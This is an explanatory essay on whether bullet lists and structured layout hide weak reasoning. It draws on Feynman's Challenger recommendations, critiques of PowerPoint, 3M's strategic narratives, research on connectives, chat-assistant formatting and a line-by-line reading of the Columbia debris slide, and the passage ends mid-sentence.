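# Bullet points, structured layout and weak reasoning

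## What is the objection to bullet points?

A bullet list is a set of short items, each marked by a dot, dash or similar symbol, usually without words showing how the items relate. Managers, engineers and military officers have used such lists to brief one another for decades, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT now use them to answer nearly every kind of question. Critics object that lists break connected reasoning into fragments and make shallow or mistaken work look thorough. Defenders reply that lists make a text easier to scan and check, and that any muddle is the writer's fault.

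An invented case shows what the critics have in mind. Suppose the manager of a clinic writes:

> The clinic should move its evening session from Tuesday to Thursday, because many of the patients who miss appointments work late on Tuesdays. But those patients also need a blood test at each visit, and the laboratory closes at five on Thursdays, so the move will help them only if the laboratory stays open later.

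For a slide, the manager might put it this way:

- Move evening session from Tuesday to Thursday
- Many no-shows work late on Tuesdays
- These patients need a blood test at each visit
- Laboratory closes at five on Thursdays
- Result: fewer missed appointments

The list keeps all the facts but drops "because", "however", "so" and "only if", which told the reader how the statements were related. The reader now has to work out alone that the fourth item, unless somebody changes it, undoes the fifth. The manager may never have noticed the conflict either, since a person can type five phrases without deciding how they fit together. A defender of lists will answer that a careful manager would add a sixth item, "Works only if the laboratory stays open", which would indeed repair the damage. But the dispute is about what people tend to do when they write and read lists, and invented examples cannot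 settle that.

### Three claims inside one complaint

The writing claim is that composing in lists lets the writer leave out reasoning. To test it, a researcher could give people the same problem, have some work it out in lists and others in connected sentences, and compare their reasoning. Ideally, the graders would not be able to tell who used which format. If the list writers reason as well as the others, the claim fails. Bad slide decks are poor evidence for the claim, because people who are rushed or have not thought a matter through may choose lists for that reason.

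According to the reading claim, a list makes missing or faulty reasoning harder for readers to notice, however the text was written. A researcher can test this by planting the same gap in a list and a prose version of one text and counting how many readers find it in each. Readers might well catch as many faults in the list, or more, because they can check the items one at a time, and that result would count against the claim. The kind of fault matters, since readers may notice a wrong figure in a list but overlook a missing "only if". A test that used only wrong figures would therefore not address the critics' main worry.

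Another objection, the impression claim, is that structured layout (headings, lists, bold type, tables) raises the judged quality of a text whatever its content. This can be tested by comparing the marks given to the same content in two layouts. The claim fails if the marks are the same, but a difference isn't enough to prove it, because the layout may have helped readers find what they needed. The strongest evidence would be cases where layout raises the mark of a wrong answer, or raises a mark for something layout cannot change, such as accuracy.

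Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A consultant might think a problem through in prose and then turn the result into bullets. If the clients admire the layout, that supports the impression claim, even though nobody skipped any reasoning. A lazy list so thin that every reader notices would support the writing claim but count against the reading claim, and it would do limited harm. The more serious worry is that bad work passes for good, which requires the reading claim or the impression claim to be true, whether or not the writing claim is.

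### From NASA's briefing books to PowerPoint

Complaints about bullet points predate the software that usually gets the blame for them. In February 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, spent a day at NASA headquarters hearing about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The report on the seals ended with a page of recommendations, and Feynman (1987) recalled that it followed NASA's universal practice of "writing everything down behind little black circles, called 'bullets.'" He used ruder language in his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), where he complained of "these little goddam bullets in our briefing books and on slides". The statistician Edward Tufte likes to repeat that line, and quotes it in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003),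 a thread on his website.

The page's style irritated Feynman, but he also saw a contradiction in its recommendations. *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (Feynman, 1988) reproduces all seven. The first describes the lack of a good secondary seal in the joint as "most critical" and recommends fixing it as soon as possible. According to the sixth, an analysis of existing data indicates that NASA can safely keep flying the existing design, provided the joints pass a leak check and meet some other conditions. Feynman asked, "What analysis?" It was a computer model of how far a piece of rubber would burn in a complicated situation, and he did not believe in it.

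A paragraph reconciling the two items would have had to give a reason, such as a model's prediction, why flying was acceptable for the present even though the joint was dangerous. The page is therefore a fair illustration of the writing claim, but not proof of it, since officials can leave out a reason in any format. It is weaker support for the reading claim, because Feynman spotted the conflict when he looked at the page. He also didn't attribute the decision to fly to the bullets. He blamed an attitude at NASA, which had concluded that a little leakage was acceptable because earlier flights had succeeded despite leaking seals.

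PowerPoint, the Microsoft program that came to dominate presentation software, went on sale in April 1987, more than a year after that briefing, according to Ian Parker's *Absolute Powerpoint*. *The New Yorker* published the essay in May 2001, when Microsoft estimated that people were giving at least thirty million PowerPoint presentations a day. Parker argues that the program "edits ideas". Even its plainest template has a heading followed by bullet points, which he says nudges the user towards "a staccato, summarizing frame of mind". Companies added their own limits, and one large American computer manufacturer told its staff to keep to seven bullets a page and seven words a line. PowerPoint's AutoContent Wizard also supplied nearly finished presentations on subjects such as "Communicating Bad News". Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, used it in 1999 to turn Lincoln's Gettysburg Address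 into slides. In *PowerPoint*, a 2003 letter to *The Lancet*, he described a world in which people must break every complex thought "into seven-word chunks".

Parker's best source is Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor who lectured with PowerPoint because his students had asked him to. Nass granted that the program "lifts the floor", meaning that a lecture is less likely to be poor. But he said it also "lowers the ceiling", because students no longer watch a lecturer think. "PowerPoint gives you the outcome, but it removes the process," he told Parker. He admitted that he had dropped a discursive book from his syllabus because he could not get it into bullets; each time he put a point down, he saw that it was not quite right. The format harmed his choice of what to teach, but it did not let him skip any thinking, because trying to write the bullets showed him that the book's ideas would not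 fit.

Parker's essay also includes a case for something like the reading claim. He writes that PowerPoint is "strangely adept at disguising the fragile foundations of a proposal", and he attributes this to the audience sitting still while the speaker sets the pace, so that a flaw has gone by before anyone can object. That is plausible for a talk, but someone reading a list on a page can stop and go back, so the claim about written lists needs its own evidence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Parker also interviewed, disagreed even about slides. He argued that ideas have many dimensions while language runs in a single line, so a well-made slide makes the logical structure of an argument easier to see.

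Tufte's pamphlet, *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, followed in May 2003, with an enlarged edition that September. Tufte (2003), in *New edition of "The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint"*, lists Feynman's line on bullets among the additions. Tufte's general thesis is that the software itself is at fault, and his best-known example is a slide that Boeing engineers prepared during the last flight of the shuttle Columbia. All three claims about lists appear within two pages of the pamphlet: bullet lists "encourage us to be lazy" (a phrase Tufte takes from an article in the *Harvard Business Review*), the outline form "ignores and conceals the causal assumptions" behind a plan, and, to the naive, lists may give "the appearance of hard-headed organized thought". Tufte treats these as though they were a single claim, and many later critics have done the same.

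William Drenttel, in Design Observer's *Edward Tufte* (2003), complained that Parker had written almost all of the pamphlet two years earlier, and better. He has a point about the attack on PowerPoint as a whole, but Tufte goes further on bullet lists. Parker writes mainly about the performance, with dimmed lights, animated charts and a speaker who will not be interrupted. Tufte singles out the list and examines what a reader can no longer learn from it.

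### Chat assistants

The complaint has since spread to AI-generated text. In October 2023, the columnist Tim Harford asked in *Ubiquitous yet hated* what the triumph of PowerPoint could teach people about generative AI, and referred his readers back to Parker's essay.

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by making these predictions repeatedly. It formats the answer in Markdown, a set of simple text codes: a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, a hyphen makes a list item, and a pair of asterisks on either side of a phrase makes it bold. The chat window turns these codes into formatted text. Because the codes are ordinary characters, a short program can count them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where visitors compare answers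 from different models, counts the headings, list items, bold phrases, blocks of computer code and emoji in each answer. It handles length separately because a longer answer may be more complete, not just more imposing.

Chat assistants use headings, lists and bold type freely. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) averaged the counts over each ChatGPT conversation in its sample and found that a typical response had between two and three headings, nearly seven bullets, about two numbered points and more than ten bold phrases. A writer for Columbia Journalism Review asked ChatGPT in February 2025 for the day's most important American news and got 441 words in ten bullets under five headings. The writer first remarked on the text's "scraggly shape". In a thread on OpenAI's own forum, *Excessive Bullet Point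 Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*, one user who wanted help with brainstorming describes scrolling through more than ten bullets at a time, and another objects that the answers try to cover every possible angle. A contributor to a programmers' forum, in the thread *I don't want to read LLM output*, repeated the older criticism that "using bullet points does not imply structured writing."

These people are annoyed, which is different from being misled. The researchers who counted ChatGPT's bullets used the total as a measure of readability and clarity, because headings and bullets can help people understand and learn. OpenAI also says that its formatting guidance, which includes "neat bullet points", is meant to make answers clear and usable. Anthropic has leaned the other way. Its *System Prompts* page publishes the standing instructions that its assistant, Claude, receives at the start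 of every conversation. In one version, Anthropic told Claude to use the minimum formatting that would keep an answer clear, and to write any list within prose as an ordinary sentence. The version for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Breunig's (2026) *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, has a separate passage on lists and bullets. Anthropic would be unlikely to keep writing such instructions if its models did not tend to overdo the formatting.

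The source of the tendency is less clear. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes it to the Markdown in the models' training, and treats other familiar habits of machine prose, such as the overuse of dashes, as forms of the same tendency. It may also come from the stage of training in which developers fit a model to people's preferences.

That stage starts with comparisons. The language model produces two answers to one question, and a rater, usually a person working from written guidelines, picks the better. From many such choices the developers train a separate reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two numbers, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

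P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives about 88. The developers adjust the reward model until these predicted chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Then they have the language model answer new questions, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but the raters' taste influences the language model either way.

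When a rater chooses between two answers, the choice does not record the reason for it. Raters may favour an answer with headings and bullets because the layout helped them follow it or because it looked diligent, and the reward model receives the same signal in both cases. It can then learn to reward the headings and bullets themselves, and the language model can learn to produce them. If the appearance of diligence does sway raters, training can pass that weakness on to the model, though how far this happens has to be measured.

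In much of this work, the rater has been replaced by a model judge, a language model that receives a question, one or more answers and written instructions, and returns a score or names a winner. It reads the Markdown codes as characters, whereas a person would see the finished page. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge that scores wordiness from 0 to 4, with 2 as the default. Under these instructions, bullet points, numbered lists and headings do not in themselves make an answer too wordy, and the judge should go by whether the content is necessary. Whoever wrote that line evidently suspected that a judge might count the layout against the answer.

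## What does an argument lose when it becomes a list?

Tufte took his phrase about laziness from *Strategic Stories*, an article by Shaw, Brown and Bromiley in the May–June 1998 *Harvard Business Review*. Gordon Shaw directed planning at 3M and had criticised hundreds of its business plans. Most of them seemed to Shaw to be lists of "good things to do" that didn't explain how 3M would beat its competitors. He began to blame the bullet format that nearly everyone used to write them.

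### The plans at 3M

Shaw and colleagues first object that bullet lists are too generic. One 3M business unit proposed three "major strategies": to reduce high delivered costs, to speed up the development and introduction of new products, and to "increase responsiveness". The item on costs had six sub-items, including "Reduce process and product costs", which adds little to the heading. Almost any company could have adopted the plan. Shaw and colleagues point out that "increase responsiveness" might have been a real strategy if it meant delivering on time in an industry where everyone else was late, but readers of the plan could not tell whether it did.

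They also object that lists leave relationships unspecified. In their view, a list can show only one of sequence, priority or membership of a set at a time, and set membership doesn't tell the reader how the items are related. If a planner numbers three strategies, the numbers may give the order in which to carry them out or their order of importance, and a reader who guesses wrong may spend the first year on the wrong strategy.

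That is true of plain bullets and numbers, but a writer can choose other marks. A contributor to *Do you like bullet points?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, likes to use plus and minus signs as bullets, so that readers can see which items support a claim and which count against it. Writers can also state the relationship in the item itself. The planners at 3M generally didn't, so their plans also left out their assumptions about how the business worked.

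Shaw and colleagues base their case on Shaw's experience of reading plans, not on an experiment. Shaw was also recommending his own alternative, the "strategic narrative", which sets out a plan in connected prose, like the memos some companies now use instead of slides. He and his colleagues argue that "writing is thinking" and that bullets let people skip the thinking. Yet they also say that good managers drafted the vague plan and could probably have supplied the detail if somebody had asked. If so, the managers had done at least some of the thinking, but their readers never saw it.

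A 3M manager quoted by Shaw and colleagues says that a flaw in the logic of a narrative plan "glares right out at you", whereas with bullets you can't tell an insight from a shopping list. This is one person's impression, and Shaw and colleagues don't report how many flaws reviewers caught in either format. They do admit that vagueness can be useful, because people who disagree can all accept the same list, and a presenter can fill in the missing connections to suit whoever is asking. A planner might therefore choose bullets out of political caution rather than laziness.

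The 1992 plan of 3M's Global Fleet Graphics division, which makes logos and markings for trucks and aircraft, shows how a narrative can explain the reasoning behind a list of goals. In bullets, the plan might have read: increase market share from 40% to 50%, regain leadership in product development, increase sales closings by 50%. The narrative version, which runs to sixteen paragraphs with the figures altered, explains that 3M's patents are expiring while three strong competitors pursue low-cost strategies, and that 3M, with its higher overheads, can't compete on price without better technology. The division therefore proposes to print and store its graphics digitally, with a system that would cost $3 million and cut delivery times from as much as four weeks to as little as three hours.

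A reader can follow the narrative's reasoning and dispute it. But the comparison is unfair, because the narrative includes facts about patents, rivals and costs that the bullets leave out. Some, perhaps most, of its advantage may come from this extra information. A fairer test would have put the same facts into a long list and asked reviewers to find the weak points in each version.

### Three goals and the stories behind them

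Another of their examples isolates the problem better, because it holds the facts fixed. A standard five-year plan, they write, might have objectives like these:

- Win 25% more market share
- Raise profits by 30%
- Launch ten new products a year

Shaw and colleagues suggest several accounts of how the goals fit together. In one, better marketing wins customers, the larger volume lowers unit costs, and the profits pay for new products. In another, the new products come first and bring in both the customers and the profits. In a third, the company expects unusually high profits anyway and spends them on advertising and new products to buy market share.

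The differences between these stories matter when something goes wrong. Suppose the laboratory falls behind and the company launches only four new products in a year. If the marketing story is right, the other two goals are still within reach, since neither depended on the laboratory. If the product story is right, both are at risk. If the windfall story is right, the profits arrive as planned but market share probably suffers. A manager who had to cut the budget would protect the advertising under the marketing story and the laboratory under the product story, but couldn't tell from the list which story was intended. Three department heads could approve the list at the same meeting while each assumed a different story.

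It is possible to count how much the list leaves open. Write the three goals on a sheet of paper and draw an arrow from one to another wherever reaching the first is supposed to help bring about the second. Each pair of goals allows three choices: no arrow, an arrow one way, or an arrow the other way. With three pairs, that makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 diagrams. Two of these run in a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise, and without them there are 25. For longer lists MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives a formula for *a*(*n*), the number of diagrams without loops that *n* items allow:

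*a*(*n*) = Σ (−1)^(*k*−1) · C(*n*, *k*) · 2^(*k*(*n*−*k*)) · *a*(*n*−*k*), summed from *k* = 1 to *n*, with *a*(0) = 1

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items that no arrow points to. Each of these *k* items may or may not have an arrow to each of the other *n*−*k* items, which gives the power of two, and the remaining items form a smaller diagram. The alternating signs correct for diagrams that would otherwise be counted more than once. For three items the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25. For four it is 543, and for five it is 29,281, according to OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*.

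These figures show how quickly the possibilities multiply when a writer adds items without saying how they relate. They don't measure how confused a reader will be. One of the 25 diagrams has no arrows at all, and anyone who knows the business will dismiss many of the others at a glance. The count also leaves out loops, although many companies hope for one in which new products raise profits that pay for more new products. And an arrow doesn't show how strong an effect is or what else it depends on.

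A planner who believed the marketing story could write it out like this (the details are invented, and the bold type marks the words that relate one statement to another):

> We will increase our market share by 25% **by** advertising to the small builders who now buy from our rivals. Profits should rise by 30%, **because** our factories have idle capacity and each extra unit will cost less to make. **If** prices hold, the added profit will pay for a laboratory that can bring out ten new products a year. **Although** new products usually lose money at first, our older lines will cover the losses.

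Linguists call such words connectives, and each one here gives a reader something to check. "By" introduces the means, so the sales department can look up whether earlier advertising won over any small builders. "Because" introduces a reason, so an accountant can find out whether the factories have idle capacity and what an extra unit would cost. "If" introduces a condition, so someone can watch prices and reopen the plan when a competitor cuts them. "Although" introduces a fact that counts against the plan, and raises the question of whether the early losses on new products come out of the 30% rise in profits. The bulleted version lists those two goals together without showing that they may conflict.

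A writer can use the same connectives in a list. One reader of the LessWrong thread noticed that its opening post used bullets but was written in full sentences, and would have read almost the same without the bullets. The reader then cut it down to fragments such as "brevity" and "lack of clarity", and doubted that anyone would remember them five minutes later. On this view, the harm comes from the fragments rather than the bullets. In practice, though, bullets and fragments tend to go together. A company rule of seven words a line leaves little room for a reason such as "because our factories have idle capacity".

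### What connectives do for a reader

Rhetorical structure theory, which the linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed in the 1980s, describes the loss more exactly. It treats a text as passages joined by relations such as cause, condition, contrast and concession. A contrast sets two things side by side ("Sales rose in Ohio but fell in Texas"). In a concession, one thing is contrary to what the reader would expect from the other ("Sales rose, although we cut the advertising"). In most relations one passage, the nucleus, matters more to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports or qualifies it. In "Take an umbrella, because it will rain", the advice is the nucleus and the forecast is the satellite.

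A list, in these terms, has several nuclei and no satellites. This structure suits a shopping list or a pilot's checklist, where each item matters on its own. But an argument consists mostly of satellites, such as reasons, conditions and exceptions. When a writer gives every item the same mark and indentation, the reader can no longer see which one is the point and which ones support or limit it. In the clinic manager's slide, the laboratory's closing time limited the whole proposal, but it looked like another fact about Thursdays.

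The theory allows for relations without a connective, and readers often work these out unaided. Sanders and Noordman (2000), in *The Role of Coherence Relations and Their Linguistic Markers in Text Processing*, tested the separate effects of the relation and the signal. They compared sentences that pose and solve a problem with sentences that merely add one fact to another, which they call a list relation. The review chapter *Processing and Understanding Discourse Relations and Connectives* reprints their examples. In the problem-solution pair, a street has been dangerous to cross for years, and the council has now decided to build a pedestrian subway. In the list pair, the council has decided to build the subway, and new traffic lights will go in nearby. Some versions signalled the relation with a phrase and others left it implicit.

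The participants read the texts on a screen, pressing a key to bring up each new piece. Then they judged whether particular statements had appeared in them, and recalled as much as they could. They read the problem-and-solution material faster, did better on the statements and remembered more of it. The signalling phrases also sped up reading but made no difference to recall.

The first of these results shows that people remember statements better when one answers the other. It isn't direct evidence against bullet points, because the "lists" in the experiment were pairs of sentences in ordinary running text. Readers might still remember the subway if it appeared in a bulleted list under the dangerous street. The result for signalling phrases gives critics of bullet points less support. If readers remember as much without the phrase, they have presumably worked out the relation for themselves.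 That is easy with a dangerous street and a subway, but much harder with three business goals that fit together in several plausible ways. The experiment also didn't test whether readers notice flaws, which is different from recall.

Losing some relations may hurt an argument more than losing others. Sanders later proposed that readers assume a causal connection by default and look for another kind only when a causal one makes no sense. Readers have more trouble with concessions. *Processing and Understanding Discourse Relations and Connectives* reviews studies in which people read concessions more slowly than causes, remembered sentences with "but" less well than sentences with "because", and found it harder to fill in a blank between two sentences when the missing link was a concession.

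If the findings from experiments on running text also hold for bullet lists, leaving out "although" does more damage than leaving out "because". A reader who sees two items with no connecting word will tend to assume that one leads to the other, and may miss that one undermines the other. The recommendations that irritated Feynman had this kind of conflict: the joint was dangerous, but NASA could keep flying. Applying the findings to lists is a guess, though it fits the cases.

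### Readers who do better with gaps

In 1996 the psychologist Danielle McNamara and three colleagues published two experiments that complicate the case for spelling everything out. Felicelli (2011) summarises the designs in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*. In one experiment, 36 pupils read either a 590-word passage from a biology textbook, an 821-word revision that clarified the subtopics, or a 1,167-word expansion that also explained how the concepts were connected. Pupils who read the revision scored better on the questions afterwards than those who read the original. The expansion sometimes helped less than the revision, possibly because it was too long for weaker readers.

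In the other experiment, 56 pupils read one of four versions of a text on heart disease. The researchers made versions more explicit by replacing pronouns with nouns, tying unfamiliar ideas to familiar ones, repeating key words and adding connectives. Pupils who knew little about the subject needed an explicit text to do well on questions that required them to combine several sentences or solve a new problem. Pupils who already knew a lot did better on those questions after reading the less explicit text. But all the pupils recalled more from the explicit text, according to Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022). McNamara and her colleagues concluded that gaps make readers work out some of the meaning themselves, and that readers with enough knowledge learn more by doing so. They called overly explicit writing "not only annoying" but an obstacle to active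 reading.

The finding is less solid than its fame suggests. Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, reviewed the tests of deeper understanding in the studies by McNamara and her co-authors. In some, explicitness made no difference. In others, knowledgeable readers gained from the sparser text, while less knowledgeable readers were either unaffected or did worse with it. Long and colleagues then gave 108 students fuller or sparer plot summaries from *Star Trek*. How the version affected what the students vividly remembered depended on how well they knew the series, so a reader's knowledge seems to matter. McNamara also qualified the original result. SoLET Lab's *Reading comprehension publications* lists a 2007 paper by O'Reilly and McNamara whose title includes the words "good texts can be better for strategic, high-knowledge readers".

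None of these experiments tested bullet points. The sparse texts were still prose, and the researchers changed much more than the connectives. Long and colleagues mention that McNamara's group added topic headings to make the overall structure clearer, so the explicit texts had one of the usual features of structured layout. Connectives are also of limited use to readers who can't follow the reasons they introduce. In later research on nine- and ten-year-olds, McNamara found that adding connecting cues without explanatory information was unlikely to be enough to help them with difficult texts.

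Executives can't always fill the gaps in a terse business plan, though a defender of lists could reasonably argue that they are knowledgeable readers and that the terseness makes them think. A pupil who knows how the heart works can fill a gap in a biology text correctly, because there is a correct answer and the pupil has the means to find it. But an executive may know the whole industry and still be unable to tell whether the planner had the marketing story or the product story in mind. Only the planner could know that, and the planner may not have decided.

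### Lists that keep their reasoning

The opening post of the LessWrong thread defends bullet points, arguing that a list exposes a writer's "cruxes", the points a disagreement depends on, so a reader can find and refute one without hunting through "meandering prose". This is true of claims that stand alone, such as the 30% profit target, which anyone can attack as too high. But readers can't attack the step from market share to profit, because the list leaves it out. Another contributor, who mostly likes bullets, worries that in a list of arguments without a "because" or a "therefore", the reader may not be able to tell whether an item under a claim is a further reason to believe it, a serious objection, or a silly objection the writer raises only to have something to answer.

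Philosophers have long had a kind of list that avoids this. They write out an argument as numbered premises, the statements it starts from, followed by a conclusion. Part of the marketing story would look like this:

> 1. If sales rise by a quarter, each unit will cost less to make.
> 2. If each unit costs less to make and prices hold, profits will rise by 30%.
> 3. Sales will rise by a quarter.
> 4. Prices will hold.
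> 5. Therefore, profits will rise by 30% (from 1, 2, 3 and 4).

The argument is valid, so if all the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and can identify it by number. If the planner forgot line 4, a careful reader would notice that line 5 no longer followed, probably sooner than in a paragraph. So a list can make faulty reasoning easier to find, which is the opposite of the reading claim. This list does so because the writer kept every "if" and "therefore" and noted which lines the conclusion depends on. Without those words and notes, it would read "lower unit costs, higher sales, stable prices, higher profits", much like the lists from 3M.

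A numbered argument works best when the conclusion follows strictly from the premises, but most plans depend on reasons that make a result likely without guaranteeing it. If a reader thinks line 4 has a 70% chance of being true, the numbering doesn't help them decide how far to trust line 5.

Other defenders value lists for drafting. The opening poster says their mind jumps about in the early stages of an idea, and a list is the easiest way to keep track of the pieces. This is compatible with Shaw and colleagues' view that writing out a full, logical statement exposes flaws, as long as the list is later developed into one. A contributor who distrusts bullets thinks many people stop too soon, often without having considered the order of their points.

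People even disagree about what it means when an idea won't go into bullets. One contributor, who habitually turns articles into bullet-point summaries, has found that the harder this is, the less an article contains. Clifford Nass, the Stanford lecturer, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the book he could not get into bullets. Both may have judged their own reading correctly, in which case we can't tell whether a text is empty or subtle from how hard it is to summarize this way.

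Writing in prose doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. Shaw and colleagues warn that a strategic story mustn't be a string of bullets joined by "and then", but a false "therefore" is worse. "Our market share will rise by 25%; therefore our profits will rise by 30%" reads smoothly, yet a company that wins customers by cutting its prices may well earn less. Readers do stumble over a connective that plainly doesn't fit, but a wrong "therefore" in a business plan is seldom so obvious. *Processing and Understanding Discourse Relations and Connectives* gives an example of the obvious kind, in which a man needs to publicise a garage sale: "However, he arranged for flyers to be made."

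Connectives can also make a text more persuasive. The same chapter describes an experiment by Kamalski, Sanders and Lentz (2008) in which persuasive texts used connectives that presented a cause as a fact, connectives that presented it as the writer's own inference, or none. "Heidi was proud because she won first prize" states a factual link. "Heidi could imagine and create things, because she won first prize" is an inference, since the prize is only the writer's evidence for her talent. Compared with no connectives, the factual kind made the texts more persuasive, while the kind that signalled an inference made readers wary. This doesn't prove that readers will accept a false link, but it suggests they are more likely to accept one stated as a fact than one presented as an inference.

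The Fleet Graphics story may have benefited from something similar. Shaw and colleagues write that anyone who finishes the full narrative will "be able to imagine" the sales force improving its performance by 50%. The condensed version they print describes new films, new adhesives and six months of training, but doesn't explain why the figure should be 50% rather than 15%. The figure sounds justified after sixteen paragraphs, but in the bullet "Increase sales closings by 50%" it looks as if it still needs justification.

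## Did a briefing slide help hide the danger to the shuttle Columbia?

On 24 January 2003, Boeing engineers showed a slide at NASA that critics of bullet points have since examined more than any other. Eight days later, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. NASA's staff left emails, logs and the transcript of a meeting, whereas nobody recorded how readers of 3M's plans responded to them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) prints many of these NASA records, so we can follow the warning from the engineers' calculations to the managers who did nothing about it.

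### The foam and the formula

Columbia took off on 16 January. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its climb. Their chairman asked a manager to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take.

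Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor responsible for most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. Boeing's analysts worked through a holiday weekend and judged from the film that the foam measured either 20 by 16 by 6 inches or 20 by 20 by 2 inches, and that it hit the wing at about 510 miles per hour. The Board later called these early estimates remarkably accurate.

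The analysts entered the figures in Crater, a formula for the depth of the hole that debris makes in the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers had adapted it from a 1966 equation for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft:

*p* = 0.0195 · (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · *d* · *f*^0.27 · (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) · *t*^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of the hole, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the debris, and *f* is its density. *V* is the part of the debris's speed straight into the tile, *V*₀ is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *t* are the tile's strength and density. If the debris doubles in length and diameter and nothing else changes, the predicted hole is twice as deep.

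The constant 0.0195 came from fitting test results. The test pieces were no larger than 3 cubic inches, because nobody believed that anything much bigger could hit the shuttle. Boeing first estimated the foam at 20 × 16 × 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times that limit. The Board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the limit. Crater was "conservative" within the tested range, meaning that it predicted more damage than the tests produced, but nobody knew how accurate it was outside that range.

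The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it on such a large piece. He didn't consult the company's more experienced analysts in California. The formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would expose the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted in the tests with small pieces and didn't account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

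The foam might also have hit the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing. A similar formula, tested on small pieces of ice, predicted that debris would pierce the panels at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not pierce the panel, since foam is less dense than ice.

All the members of the team wanted photographs. Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair, wrote on 21 January that without them the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". The next morning Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight, stopped two colleagues' approach to the military. She had asked several people whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, but not the engineers studying the damage. The engineers gathered that they would have to show a "mandatory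 need", which was hard to do without the pictures. On 23 January they discussed adding a slide in support of photographs to their presentation, but eventually dropped the idea.

### The slide, line by line

At seven the next morning, Boeing and United Space Alliance staff presented the team's findings to Don McCormack, the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, which gave engineering support to the flight. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. One slide dealt with how far to trust Crater's predictions about the tiles. This version rewords it in plainer English but keeps the order and the indentation:

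- Title: test data indicate "conservatism" about foam getting through tiles
  - We reviewed the foam tests behind Crater, along with some newer data
    - Crater greatly overpredicted how far foam gets through the coating
      - Breaking the coating depends on the foam's speed towards the tile
        - This varies with the size of the piece (200 feet per second for 3 cubic inches, for example)
      - Soft foam needs a lot of energy to get through the hard coating
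        - Tests show that it can happen, given enough mass and speed
      - Once through, however, foam can do serious damage
        - Small differences in energy can then make a big difference to the tile
    - This flight is far outside the range of the tests
      - The foam was 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests

Tufte analysed the original soon after the accident, and the Board printed his annotated copy on page 191 of its report, in a box headed "Engineering by Viewgraphs". The Board counts six levels of hierarchy for eleven simple sentences. (The sixth level is apparently the bracketed example, which is how Harris (2004), in *Missing the Point*, an article for the magazine *Government Executive*, describes the slide.)

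Tufte says that "conservatism" in the slide's title refers to the choice of test models. A manager could easily take it to mean that the damage to the wing was probably less than the engineers had predicted. Tufte suggests a more honest title: "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

The item on Crater's overprediction is true of the tests, but it appears long before the line giving the size of the test pieces. From the item on speed, readers learn that the speed needed to break the coating "varies with" the size of the debris, but not in which direction. They presumably wanted to know whether a piece 640 times as large could break the coating at a much lower speed. The list of three business goals had a similar gap.

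The tests had also shown that foam could break through a tile's coating. On the slide this became "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity". Tufte complains about the vague "it", which refers to damage to the tiles. To work this out, a reader has to go back to the previous line, which is a reassuring one about how much energy the foam would need. The engineers did use a connective, "Conversely", at the start of the next item to mark the turn from reassurance to danger, but they put it three levels below the title, inside the branch about Crater overpredicting.

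The slide uses "significant" or "significantly" five times, never in the statistical sense. In the line on Crater's overprediction, the word describes an error in tests that were largely irrelevant to this flight. Elsewhere, in Tufte's reading, it covers enough damage to kill everyone on board. Near the bottom, the slide describes the flight as "significantly outside of test database", which means by a factor of 640 in volume. The engineers gave the two volumes but not the ratio.

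Connected prose makes the problem with the argument easier to see:

> In tests with pieces of foam up to three cubic inches, Crater predicted more damage than the foam caused. But the piece that hit Columbia measured about 1,920 cubic inches, so we can't tell from the tests whether Crater overestimates the damage in this case. The tests do show that foam can break a tile's coating if it is heavy and fast enough, and that a little extra energy can then do serious damage.

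The first sentence supports the slide's title, and the second takes the support away. Nothing is left of the claim that the test data are reassuring about this flight. This version benefits from hindsight, though, since whoever writes it now knows which fact deserved the "but". The engineers, who had decided to discount Crater's result, would probably have written something more like this:

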